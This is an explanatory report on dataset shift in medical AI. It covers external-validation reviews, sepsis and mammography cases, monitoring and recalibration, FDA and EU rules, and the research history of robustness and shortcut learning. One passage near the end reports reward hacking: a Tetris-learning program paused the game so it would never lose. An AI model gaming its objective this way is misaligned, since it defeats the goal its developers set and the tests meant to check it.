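Outsiders could see part of Zillow's problem before the company announced it, because asking prices are public. On 31 October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed many homes for less than it had paid. Asking prices and sales of similar homes also gave Zillow an earlier but less certain warning than its own resales could.

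### Faster answers than in a hospital, and people who react

The delay before the right answer arrives varies as much inside medicine as outside it.

| Model | What provides the right answer | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | The patient's record | Hours to days |
| Google Flu Trends | Official counts of doctor visits | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Camera traps | An expert looking at the picture | A month or more |
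| Zillow Offers | The resale of the home | 3 to 6 months |
| Breast screening in one service | Enough cancers to measure sensitivity | A year or more |

Quick feedback did not guarantee that errors were corrected quickly. Google received official flu figures every week but still published overestimates for two years. The overestimates did Google little harm, and health officials had their own figures to rely on. By contrast, the Michigan nurses who complained about sepsis alerts early in the pandemic had to deal with every false alert themselves.

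Hospitals also have an advantage with images, because using a program to read a mammogram doesn't change how a tumour looks. A threshold set on last year's images can therefore remain valid if the equipment stays the same. But flu searches changed when Google altered its suggestions, and Zillow's purchases depended on which owners liked its offers. Sepsis alarms are closer to these two cases, because live alerts can affect which patients count as having sepsis. A hospital that recalibrates an alarm on records from when it was live is therefore using data that the alarm has already influenced.

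## How often performance falls at new sites, and what the cases have in common

Most of the cases above became well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a model does worse at a new site. Reviews that gather all the published external tests in a field give a better estimate.

### Eighty-six radiology algorithms

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, looked for peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that had tested a deep-learning program on outside images. They found 83 studies of 86 algorithms, nearly half of them for the chest. They compared internal and external results on a scale from 0 to 1, such as AUC. The numbers below follow from the percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

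| Change from internal to external test | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) performed at least slightly worse on external data, though the drop was less than 0.05 for 28 of them. External datasets were usually smaller than the development ones, so chance alone could easily shift a result by 0.05, but it would raise results about as often as it lowered them. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and rose by that much for only 4.

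A 0.05 fall in AUC can increase ranking errors by half. If the AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model rates the healthy patient as more likely to be sick rises from 10% to 15%.

Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that predicted the size of the fall. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it had a significant effect, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. The 86 algorithms covered so many different organs, diseases and machines that the analysis could have missed a real benefit from varied training data. Still, a hospital cannot assume that an algorithm will work on its patients just because the training set was large.

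### Newer reviews

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that use intensive-care records, not images, to predict which patients will deteriorate. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at a new hospital. The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, almost the same proportions as in radiology. The average fall, calculated with little weight given to extreme results, was 0.037. Two public American databases supplied data for 83% of the externally tested studies, so the findings may not hold in other countries.

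Both reviews mainly measure how well models rank patients. That measure would not have revealed the problem in Grampian and London, where the AUC stayed high while the mammography programs flagged far too many women. The share of programs that make worse decisions at a new site may therefore be higher than the share with a lower AUC.

Newer reviews of imaging and related tests are smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, from October 2025, covers six studies, all of which found lower performance on external data. In one, sensitivity barely changed (85% and 86%), but specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. If the only problem had been a wrong threshold, sensitivity would normally have risen as specificity fell, so the model had probably become worse at ranking patients with the condition above those without it.

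Results can vary widely even for one disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, from September 2026, lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a new hospital, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A model based on movement and handwriting averaged about 82% for sensitivity and specificity, but only 38% to 65% (guessing would score 50%) on people whose language was not in its training data.

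### Publication bias, and results that improve

Published tests may understate the usual fall in performance if developers leave out tests their models failed at other sites, or overstate it if independent researchers are keener to write up striking failures than uneventful successes. Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limitation, while Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of it. Nobody knows how the models in the other 488 intensive-care studies would have performed at a new hospital.

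A better external result doesn't prove that a model transfers well. Yu and colleagues warn that the new images may be unusually easy, or may contain a marker or text that reveals the diagnosis. The largest improvement in their review was on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one model whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at a new site. The review suggests that the proportion of growths that turned cancerous may have differed between the two groups of patients. A different proportion alone would not change the AUC, so the patients probably differed in other ways too. Another model's AUC rose slightly, from 0.849 to 0.861, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated at the new site.

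### What regulators' documents reveal

In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) summarise their 2021 study of 130 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised since 2015. The public documents for 93 of them did not report a test at more than one site; four mentioned a single site, and 89 gave no number. Only four of the 130 had been through a prospective study, which collects its data while the device is in use.

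Wu and colleagues also trained a pneumothorax model separately at three American hospitals and tested each version at the other two, where accuracy fell substantially. Among patients in Boston, the AUC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the version trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the versions trained at the other two hospitals. They attribute the variation to patient demographics. But the hospitals probably also differed in their machines, labels and share of patients with chest drains, and the test did not separate these factors.

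Reporting of multi-site tests has since improved. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to label the FDA summaries of 1,227 AI devices. The share mentioning a test at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with a prospective study stayed at about 10%. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4.1's labels for multi-site testing matched earlier hand-made labels for 86% of devices.

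Many devices still have no published clinical test. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined documents for 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not include this information for the other 180. Almost all the devices had come through a route that requires the maker to show equivalence to a product already on the market but does not always require clinical testing.

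None of these surveys counts external tests exactly. The public summary may omit a test that appears in the full application to the FDA, which often runs to hundreds of pages. Conversely, a test at several sites is not external if those sites also supplied the training data.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What changed | What the model relied on | What failed | In use? | How people found out | What helped |
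|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | Hospital, machines, prevalence, labels | Partly the look of each hospital's images | Ranking | No | Test at other hospitals | Equal prevalence at the training hospitals made the internal test honest |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Source of the images | Which collection an image came from | Ranking | Rarely, if at all | External tests, swapping text between images | Both classes from the same hospitals and months |
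| Mammograms in Grampian and London | Machines and their software | Probably real signs of cancer, but scores varied with the machine | Threshold | Tests did not affect care | Recall rates, image headers | New thresholds |
| Tissue slides | Stain, scanner, laboratory | Partly the laboratory's signature | Mostly ranking, sometimes threshold | Mostly research | Keeping whole hospitals out of training | A few local slides, further training |
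| Eye screening in Thailand | Lighting and photography | A quality filter that worked as intended | Neither: the program refused images | Yes, under supervision | Watching nurses at work | Specialists reviewed the refused images |
| Skin lesions | Skin tone, kinds of cancer, photographs | Mostly common cancers on light skin | Both | One was available online | New images with biopsy results | Fine-tuning on similar images |
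| Epic's first sepsis model | Patients, definitions, then COVID-19 | Partly doctors' own orders | Ranking, then too many alerts | Yes, widely | University tests, nurses' complaints | A new model with local training |
| Wildlife cameras | Location | Partly the background | Naming the species | Research test | Keeping whole cameras out of training | Cropping, careful retraining |
| Google Flu Trends | Searches and the search engine | Partly signs of winter | Size of the estimates | Yes | Official flu figures | Correcting for recent errors (in a later analysis) |
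| Zillow Offers | House-price growth | Past sales | Forecasts, and managers' decisions | Yes | Asking prices and resales | Nothing: Zillow closed it |

Research models mostly ranked cases poorly, which researchers discovered by testing them on data from a hospital or camera left out of training. Nurses noticed the refused photographs in Thailand and the extra sepsis alerts in Michigan because both created work for them. Staff are much less likely to notice when a program misses a cancer, so such failures are probably underrepresented among the known cases. Researchers found the low scores on one make of mammography machine in Switzerland by comparing three makes.

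### Similar falls, different faults

The same fall in accuracy can have different causes that need different fixes. A model that has learned to recognise which hospital an image came from needs training data in which hospital and disease are unrelated, while one trained on almost no images of cancers on dark skin needs more of those images.

A new threshold may be enough to correct for a software update on a mammography machine. A correction for a change in people's behaviour may not last, because the behaviour can change again, as happened with flu searches.

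Sometimes measured performance falls only because the test labels are wrong or follow a different definition, as with sepsis. Retraining a good model to match faulty labels would make it worse.

### Why the data alone may not identify the cause

The cause of a statistical change may be uncertain even when the change itself is clear. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models in which an input's relation to the outcome differs between sites.

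In one example, a model predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether a patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Doctors at the training clinic prescribe it only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription means that severe dementia is close. Another clinic prescribes it at the first signs, so the model overestimates the risk there. The simplest repair is to drop the prescription from the model and rely on a biological marker of the disease, which should mean the same at both clinics.

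The second example is a model that predicts readmission for heart failure, trained at a hospital that admits only very ill patients. Suppose 10% of a population of 1,000 has severe asthma, 10% has serious heart failure, and the two conditions are unrelated. The hospital admits everyone with either condition but only one in ten of the rest.

| Share with serious heart failure | Whole population | Admitted patients |
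|---|---|---|
| With severe asthma | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Without severe asthma | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 171 (53%) |

Among the admitted patients, asthma appears to protect against heart failure. The link exists only because of the admission policy, and it would weaken or vanish at a hospital that admits more freely. Here Butler and colleagues propose giving each training patient a weight of

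1 ÷ probability of admission for someone with the same conditions

Each of the 81 admitted patients with neither condition then counts ten times, for a total of 810, and the share of people without asthma who have heart failure returns to 90 of 900. The developers need data on people the hospital turned away to calculate the weights.

In both examples, an analyst would see that an input predicts the outcome differently at the new site. To choose the right repair, the analyst would need to know how doctors prescribe and whom hospitals admit. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams of real systems are often incomplete or wrong, so a repair based on one still needs testing.

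### Dividing a fall between scanner and annotator

A model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI scans can score worse because the scanner is different (acquisition) or because another expert draws the reference outlines differently (annotation). Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each cause contributes in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They used data from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators.

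The method estimates how far performance would fall if only one of these changed. A classifier learns to tell the training data from the new data, and its output provides weights that make the training data resemble the new data in that one respect. The effects may not simply add up, so the method uses Shapley values, which average over the possible orders of change. If *A* is the fall from acquisition alone, *B* the fall from annotation alone and *T* the fall from both together, then

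acquisition's share = ½ × [*A* + (*T* − *B*)]

annotation's share = ½ × [*B* + (*T* − *A*)]

With falls of 4, 6 and 12 points, for example, acquisition accounts for 5 points and annotation for 7.

The researchers ran one experiment that changed the annotator and another that changed the centre. They measured performance mainly by the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's.

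| Contribution to the change in Dice score | New annotator | New centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 7.4% ± 8.9 | 2.6% ± 5.8 |
| Acquisition | 1.6% ± 7.1 | 6.5% ± 9.1 |

Shared rules for drawing outlines would therefore help most in the first setting, and more similar scans would help most in the second. But the spreads are larger than the averages, so the main cause could differ in any single comparison. The experiments were also designed to make one cause dominate, so the result is mainly a check that the method can identify that cause.

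The method also assigned part of the change to the factor that was supposed to stay the same. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have labelled different cases or changed their habits over time. The estimates could also be wrong, and the researchers recommend testing the method on artificial data with known causes.

### Documented harm and inferred harm

None of the medical studies in the table traced a patient's death or injury to dataset shift. They documented burdens such as extra trips for Thai patients and extra alerts for nurses. The possible harm to health is mostly inferred from accuracy. The eye-screening program that missed urgent cases among American veterans was tested on stored images that human readers had already graded. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know whether staff relied on the program, whether someone else caught its mistakes and whether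 earlier treatment would have helped.

Official reports of adverse events do not fill this gap. Li and colleagues analysed 1,841 reports about AI devices and found that the most common problem was an incorrect or imprecise result. But many reports concerned faulty hardware, and one described a patient who died in an MRI scanner after a camera's position had kept staff from seeing her distress. Li and colleagues also warn of under-reporting. If nobody knows that a program missed a cancer, the error is unlikely to be reported.

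Devices whose FDA summaries mentioned clinical testing had a 57% lower rate of first reports (95% interval 25% to 76%). The analysis was exploratory, so it does not show that testing prevented the problems.

Few studies measure patients' health directly. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the devices cleared by early December 2025 to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. A model's accuracy does not always show whether it will help patients. Epic's sepsis alarm helped patients in the Cleveland trial, although the model had done poorly at ranking patients by risk in Michigan.

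## Local testing, recalibration and monitoring: what hospitals and regulators do

Public documents rarely show how a program will perform at a particular hospital, so a hospital that wants to know usually has to run its own tests. Researchers disagree about whether better models could ever make local testing unnecessary.

### Should a model work everywhere?

Many medical journals require researchers to test a model on patients from other hospitals, and companies would rather sell one product everywhere than tailor it to each buyer. Both treat a model that works everywhere as the ideal. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* that this ideal is often out of reach and can distract from useful tools. They imagine a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. It helps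 one hospital prevent outbreaks but fails at a partner hospital without the same policy on antibiotic use. They think the first hospital should keep using it, and that a model should at minimum keep working on future patients at its own hospital.

A model may even be accurate because of local habits of care. Many deaths in intensive care follow doctors' decisions to stop treatment, so a model that predicts deaths is largely predicting those decisions. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) add that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that result would need explaining, because patients and care differ so much between them.

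*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the risk of dying from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The expected ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

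Some of this variation would remain even if a model's probabilities were right everywhere, because patients who resemble each other are harder to rank by risk. When researchers tested 104 models of heart disease risk on new patients, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of that fall came from the new patients being more alike.

Youssef and colleagues would replace external tests with tests at each hospital, before use and periodically afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues also want local tests, but alongside more external tests at many sites. The second position seems better, because a hospital choosing between two products has no local results for either and can at least use external tests to judge which one is worth trying.

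The main difficulty with local testing is that small hospitals have too few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. A rural hospital that admits 1,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop sepsis, would need five to ten years to collect that many cases, and by then it would probably have a different model. This hospital would benefit most from a model that works everywhere. Failing that, it could pool its data with similar hospitals, or it could use a model from a neighbour with similar practices, an approach that Futoma and colleagues suggest may work.

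A model can also pass a local test for bad reasons. One that recognises chest drains, or reacts to doctors' antibiotic orders, may pass every test at its own hospital until the hospital's practices change. Futoma and colleagues advise asking whether a model is "right for the right reasons", but a hospital that has bought a closed commercial product may have no way to find out.

How well a model transfers between hospitals probably depends on its inputs. A tumour looks much the same in Aberdeen and London, and the mammography programs that needed new thresholds there still ranked women well. Futoma and colleagues say that broad transfer might also be feasible in eye screening. Hospital records reflect local routines much more closely than images do, so the case for local training is stronger for models that use them.

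### From installation to live use

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital can introduce a model in stages. PACS-AI is free software that takes images from a hospital's archive, runs models on the hospital's own computers and shows the results in an image viewer. Six Canadian centres have installed it, but only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it on current patients. The other four mainly analyse old images.

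One of its models, CathEF, estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Doctors treating a heart attack need to know this, but an ultrasound scan is often unavailable during the procedure. CathEF makes its estimate from the angiogram, an X-ray video of the heart's arteries that the doctors are recording anyway.

The hospital first has to check that it has installed the model correctly. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of a common software library processed images differently and changed the models' results. They now supply ten test examinations with each model so that a hospital can confirm its output matches the developers'. An audit of their own collection also found missing files and one model whose description named the wrong type of image.

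The model then runs silently, processing current patients' images without showing doctors its output. This shows whether the right images reach the model and how its scores are distributed on local equipment. It also produces records that the model has not influenced. Youssef and colleagues recommend using these records to adjust the model to local patients, and say that even a small amount of local data can help.

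Next, the hospital uses the silent scores and the patients' eventual diagnoses to choose a threshold. The choice depends on what staff will do with a positive result. DeepRV, another of the Montreal models, screens for weakness on the right side of the heart. Only 27.7% of the patients it flags have the problem, but 95.8% of those it clears do not. A flag is therefore a reason to order an ultrasound scan, not to start treatment. The manufacturer's threshold may be badly wrong, as Mia's was in Grampian.

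The hospital should test the model and threshold on patients whose data it did not use to choose either one. For CathEF, the two heart institutes compared the model's estimates with ultrasound scans of 207 patients. The AUC was 0.84 for detecting mildly or severely reduced pumping and 0.90 for the more serious cases alone. CathEF did worse when the blockage was in the right coronary artery and when the scan took place more than two days after the angiogram. The second result may not be due to model error, because a heart can recover or worsen between the two tests.

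In live use, doctors see a model's result beside the images and decide what to do. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the Montreal institute's three models received 607 tasks and completed 515. The other 92 failed because the examination contained no suitable angiogram. The software displays a reason whenever a model does not run. Without one, staff could mistake a blank for a normal result.

Doctors can approve or reject each result, and must choose a reason if they reject it. Over 13 weeks they rated 638 results and approved 78.1%. The most common complaint, in 41 cases, was that the model had missed something important. These ratings help find faults but don't measure accuracy, because they cover only 14.9% of the results and doctors look more often at flagged or doubtful cases.

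### When to switch a model off

A hospital needs to decide in advance what would make it withdraw a model, because after months of use staff may depend on the model and explain away signs that it is failing. PACS-AI tracks the approval rate and triggers a review if it drops below a limit, which each hospital can set. If a model's accuracy for some group of patients falls too far behind, the model goes back to silent running. If the problem persists, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

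Kadoury and colleagues do not say what limits they use or describe having to withdraw a model, so this part of the design is still unproven. They built the platform they report on, and they acknowledge that they have not shown any effect on patients' health. Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 is better evidence that a hospital can act quickly, but nurses' complaints prompted that decision.

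### What monitoring can detect before outcomes arrive

The quickest check is on the inputs. A hospital can compare this month's patients or images with those from the period when it tested the model. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that do not overlap. For two distributions P and Q with average M,

distance = √(½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M))

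where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all categories, of P × log₂(P ÷ M). Suppose 10% of a clinic's images came from its new scanner in January and 50% in June. M is then 30% for the new scanner and 70% for the old one, and the distance is 0.38.

That figure shows that something has changed, but the model may still perform as well as before. If it is equally accurate on images from both scanners, the alarm is false. A concept shift can also make a model's predictions much less accurate without any change in the inputs. Simple checks are often more useful than an overall distance. In Grampian, an alert for any new software version in the image headers would have caught the update immediately.

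Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of kidney injury that compared changes in inputs with actual loss of accuracy. Davis and colleagues trained several types of model on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The patients became older, more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, and they took different medicines. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The study did not test an automatic drift alarm, but a hospital that monitored only the inputs could not have known that the models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before while overestimating their probabilities.

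The share of patients a model flags is also available immediately, and the London breast-screening team used it to correct Google's thresholds. But it can rise simply because more people are ill.

To learn about accuracy sooner, a hospital can ask specialists to check a random sample of results. This works well for common conditions and poorly for rare ones. Suppose specialists review 300 patients whom a program cleared and find no missed disease. The true rate of missed disease among cleared patients is then probably below 1%, by a standard approximation (3 ÷ 300). That is reassuring if a third of patients have the disease. In breast screening, where about eight women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that missed every cancer would pass this check about 9% of the time. Reviewing cases that scored just below the threshold would find more misses for the same effort, though it could not give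 an overall rate.

### Why retraining can make a model worse

Retraining on recent local data can fail to correct for shift when there are too few examples, as happened with the wildlife cameras. It can also fail because the model has changed the outcomes in the data. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags, the predicted events do not happen.

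In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same warning signs, 40% would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat anyone with a score of at least 30%, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations.

| | Score for these patients | Do staff treat them? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 400 |
| Original model | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Model retrained on those results | 20% | No | 400 |

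While the original model is in use, it seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although its scores are exactly right for untreated patients. The retrained model matches the new records but no longer produces the alerts that had kept patients well. Recalibrating the original model to lower its probabilities would cause the same harm.

But sometimes a model really does overestimate risk. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The researchers thought that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate. If care has improved for all patients, regardless of their predicted risk, the model needs recalibrating. Outcome figures alone are not enough to distinguish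 this case from the example in the table.

Hospitals can avoid this problem by recalibrating on records from the silent period, or on patients whose alerts staff could not see, such as the comparison group in MetroHealth's sepsis trial. But silent-period records go out of date, and withholding alerts is hard to justify once a hospital knows they help. The remaining option is to include treatment in the model and estimate what would have happened without it, which depends on accurate records of who received treatment and why.

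### How many American hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

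The US government report *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives higher figures because it also counts hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023: most or all models | 2023: at least some | 2024: most or all models | 2024: at least some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
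| Tested accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored after installation | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

Nong's percentages are close to those for "most or all models" in 2023, so she and her colleagues probably used that stricter count. Testing became more thorough within a year, but the figures may overstate how much hospitals test. About half of the hospitals did not respond in 2024, and 15% of those using models did not know whether anyone had tested their accuracy. The percentages also don't measure the quality of the tests. Since hospitals still commonly install sepsis alarms without a local test, some probably test late, superficially or only their other models.

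Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to have models and to test them. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Hospitals tested billing and outpatient models less often than inpatient models. Nong told the Association of Health Care Journalists that billing and scheduling tools can also worsen disparities (*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

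These surveys covered models built into or launched from the patient record, so they provide little information about imaging programs. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 55% of hospitals used AI to help read images in 2025. Of those hospitals, 73% got it only from sources other than their records-system vendor. The paper gives no figures for local testing.

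### American rules on changing a model

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or performance. This rule is poorly suited to models that need frequent updates. Futoma and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 for models that update themselves.

When a company applies to the FDA to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without applying again. For example, a plan could cover retraining the model for a new scanner. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Companies do not have to submit a plan, and a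 plan helps only if somebody notices that the model needs changing.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duties.

### European duties, postponed to 2028

The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring makers of high-risk systems to use training data that reflect the setting where the system will operate and to design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must monitor these systems in use and, if they have reason to think one endangers patients, inform the maker and suspend its use.

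These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. National Law Review lists medical devices among the products affected, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Until then, device makers remain under the EU's existing device law, which already requires them to monitor their products after sale.

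Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

These duties, in their present form, may never apply to medical devices. The European Commission proposed a reform of the device laws in December 2025, and *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (Trevino, September 2026) described it as still under debate. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release from Germany's TÜV association, warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association represents companies that test and certify products, so it has a commercial interest in keeping devices under the Act.

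## How the failures entered machine-learning research agendas

A 2009 book introduced the term "dataset shift" nine years before Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia model at other hospitals. Its editors argued from everyday practice, using spam filters as their example. The WILDS team lists other early work on labelling parts of speech, judging the sentiment of text, classifying land cover and analysing cells in a laboratory.

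In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros published *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, which Geirhos and colleagues recommend as a comprehensive overview of dataset biases in computer vision. These biases are systematic peculiarities of a collection, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass. The problem was therefore already known when COVID-19 models recognised which collection an X-ray came from.

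### A safety agenda without hospital failures

Dataset shift became a standard topic in AI safety through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It lists five research problems related to accidents, the last of which is robustness to "distributional shift", its term for dataset shift. The running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals, it may do a lot of damage in an office, and if it has never seen a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted a model in an unfamiliar setting to perform well often, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

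"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes only one actual failure in its section on distributional shift, and some of its authors had seen it themselves. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes. The section's medical example, a wrong diagnosis made so confidently that nobody checks it, is hypothetical. The paper came out in June 2016, over a year before CheXNet and two years before the pneumonia and camera-trap studies, so those failures cannot have inspired it.

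Amodei and colleagues saw small accidents as a concrete threat once machine learning controlled industrial processes or health-related systems, and thought such accidents could make people lose trust in the technology. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, but wanted methods that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful. They avoided arguing from superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

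They also explained why the usual correction for covariate shift is hard to rely on. It gives each training example the weight

weight = p\*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

where p₀(x) is how common such an input was in training and p\*(x) is how common it is in use. Suppose older patients make up 1% of 1,000 training patients but half of the patients at a new hospital. Each of the ten older patients then counts 50 times, and together they carry half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on ten people. The method also assumes that the relation between input and outcome is the same in both places. Nobody can check that without outcomes from the new hospital, and Amodei and colleagues warned that this could lead to silent failures.

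*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes an attempt to find a real-world case for each of three problems from the 2016 list. The researchers then looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

### Attackers with realistic aims

A separate group of researchers worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. By 2018, dozens of papers had proposed defences against very small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, could not find a real system where it made sense to assume that an attacker's changes must be invisible. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which can also happen in strong wind.

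Their applied examples are mostly from security, such as spam, malware and pirated video streams, where people already try to fool classifiers, and none is medical. They argued that researchers who claim to improve security should change course and study threats that real systems face. Many proposed defences also made models less accurate on ordinary images, which would help an attacker who just tries one image after another until one fools the model.

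Gilmer and colleagues recommended testing models on kinds of change that developers kept out of training. They considered this a more reliable measure than accuracy against tiny worst-case changes, though still a limited one. The test resembles keeping a whole hospital out of the training data, except that an opponent may be causing the shift.

### The pneumonia model as a standard example

The hospital failures became prominent in these papers in 2020. Geirhos and colleagues opened with examples of shortcut learning that included the pneumonia model, a network that missed cows when they were not on grass (for which they cite the camera-trap study), face-recognition programs with high error rates for minority groups, and an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men. They argued that many such failures were symptoms of one problem, and that understanding it had become urgent because machine learning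 had a growing influence on society, in areas such as self-driving cars, job applications and cancer screening.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they discussed reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its stated goal. One program that was supposed to learn Tetris paused the game so that it would never lose. They treated this as another shortcut, and so included the medical failures and the safety agenda in the same argument. They did not list long-term risk from AI among their reasons for studying shortcuts.

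### Underspecification: equal test scores, different models

A model may learn a shortcut because it is the best predictor in the training data. Surgical ink around skin lesions can be such a shortcut, because doctors sometimes draw it in response to something the photograph does not show. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a different fault, in which the training data do not settle which rule the model should learn.

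The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified because many pairs of numbers solve it. Similarly, a training procedure is **underspecified** if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. If R(f) is the expected error of model f on that source, the candidates are

F\* = all models f for which R(f) is close to the lowest achievable value

Any model in F\* can pass an ordinary test, including models that will do badly at another hospital. Which model the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

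Researchers can tell the two faults apart by training the same model many times. If the data favour a shortcut, all the copies should have the same defect. If the data don't favour any one solution, the copies should perform similarly on the ordinary test but differently on a stress test, which uses inputs chosen or altered to probe a particular weakness.

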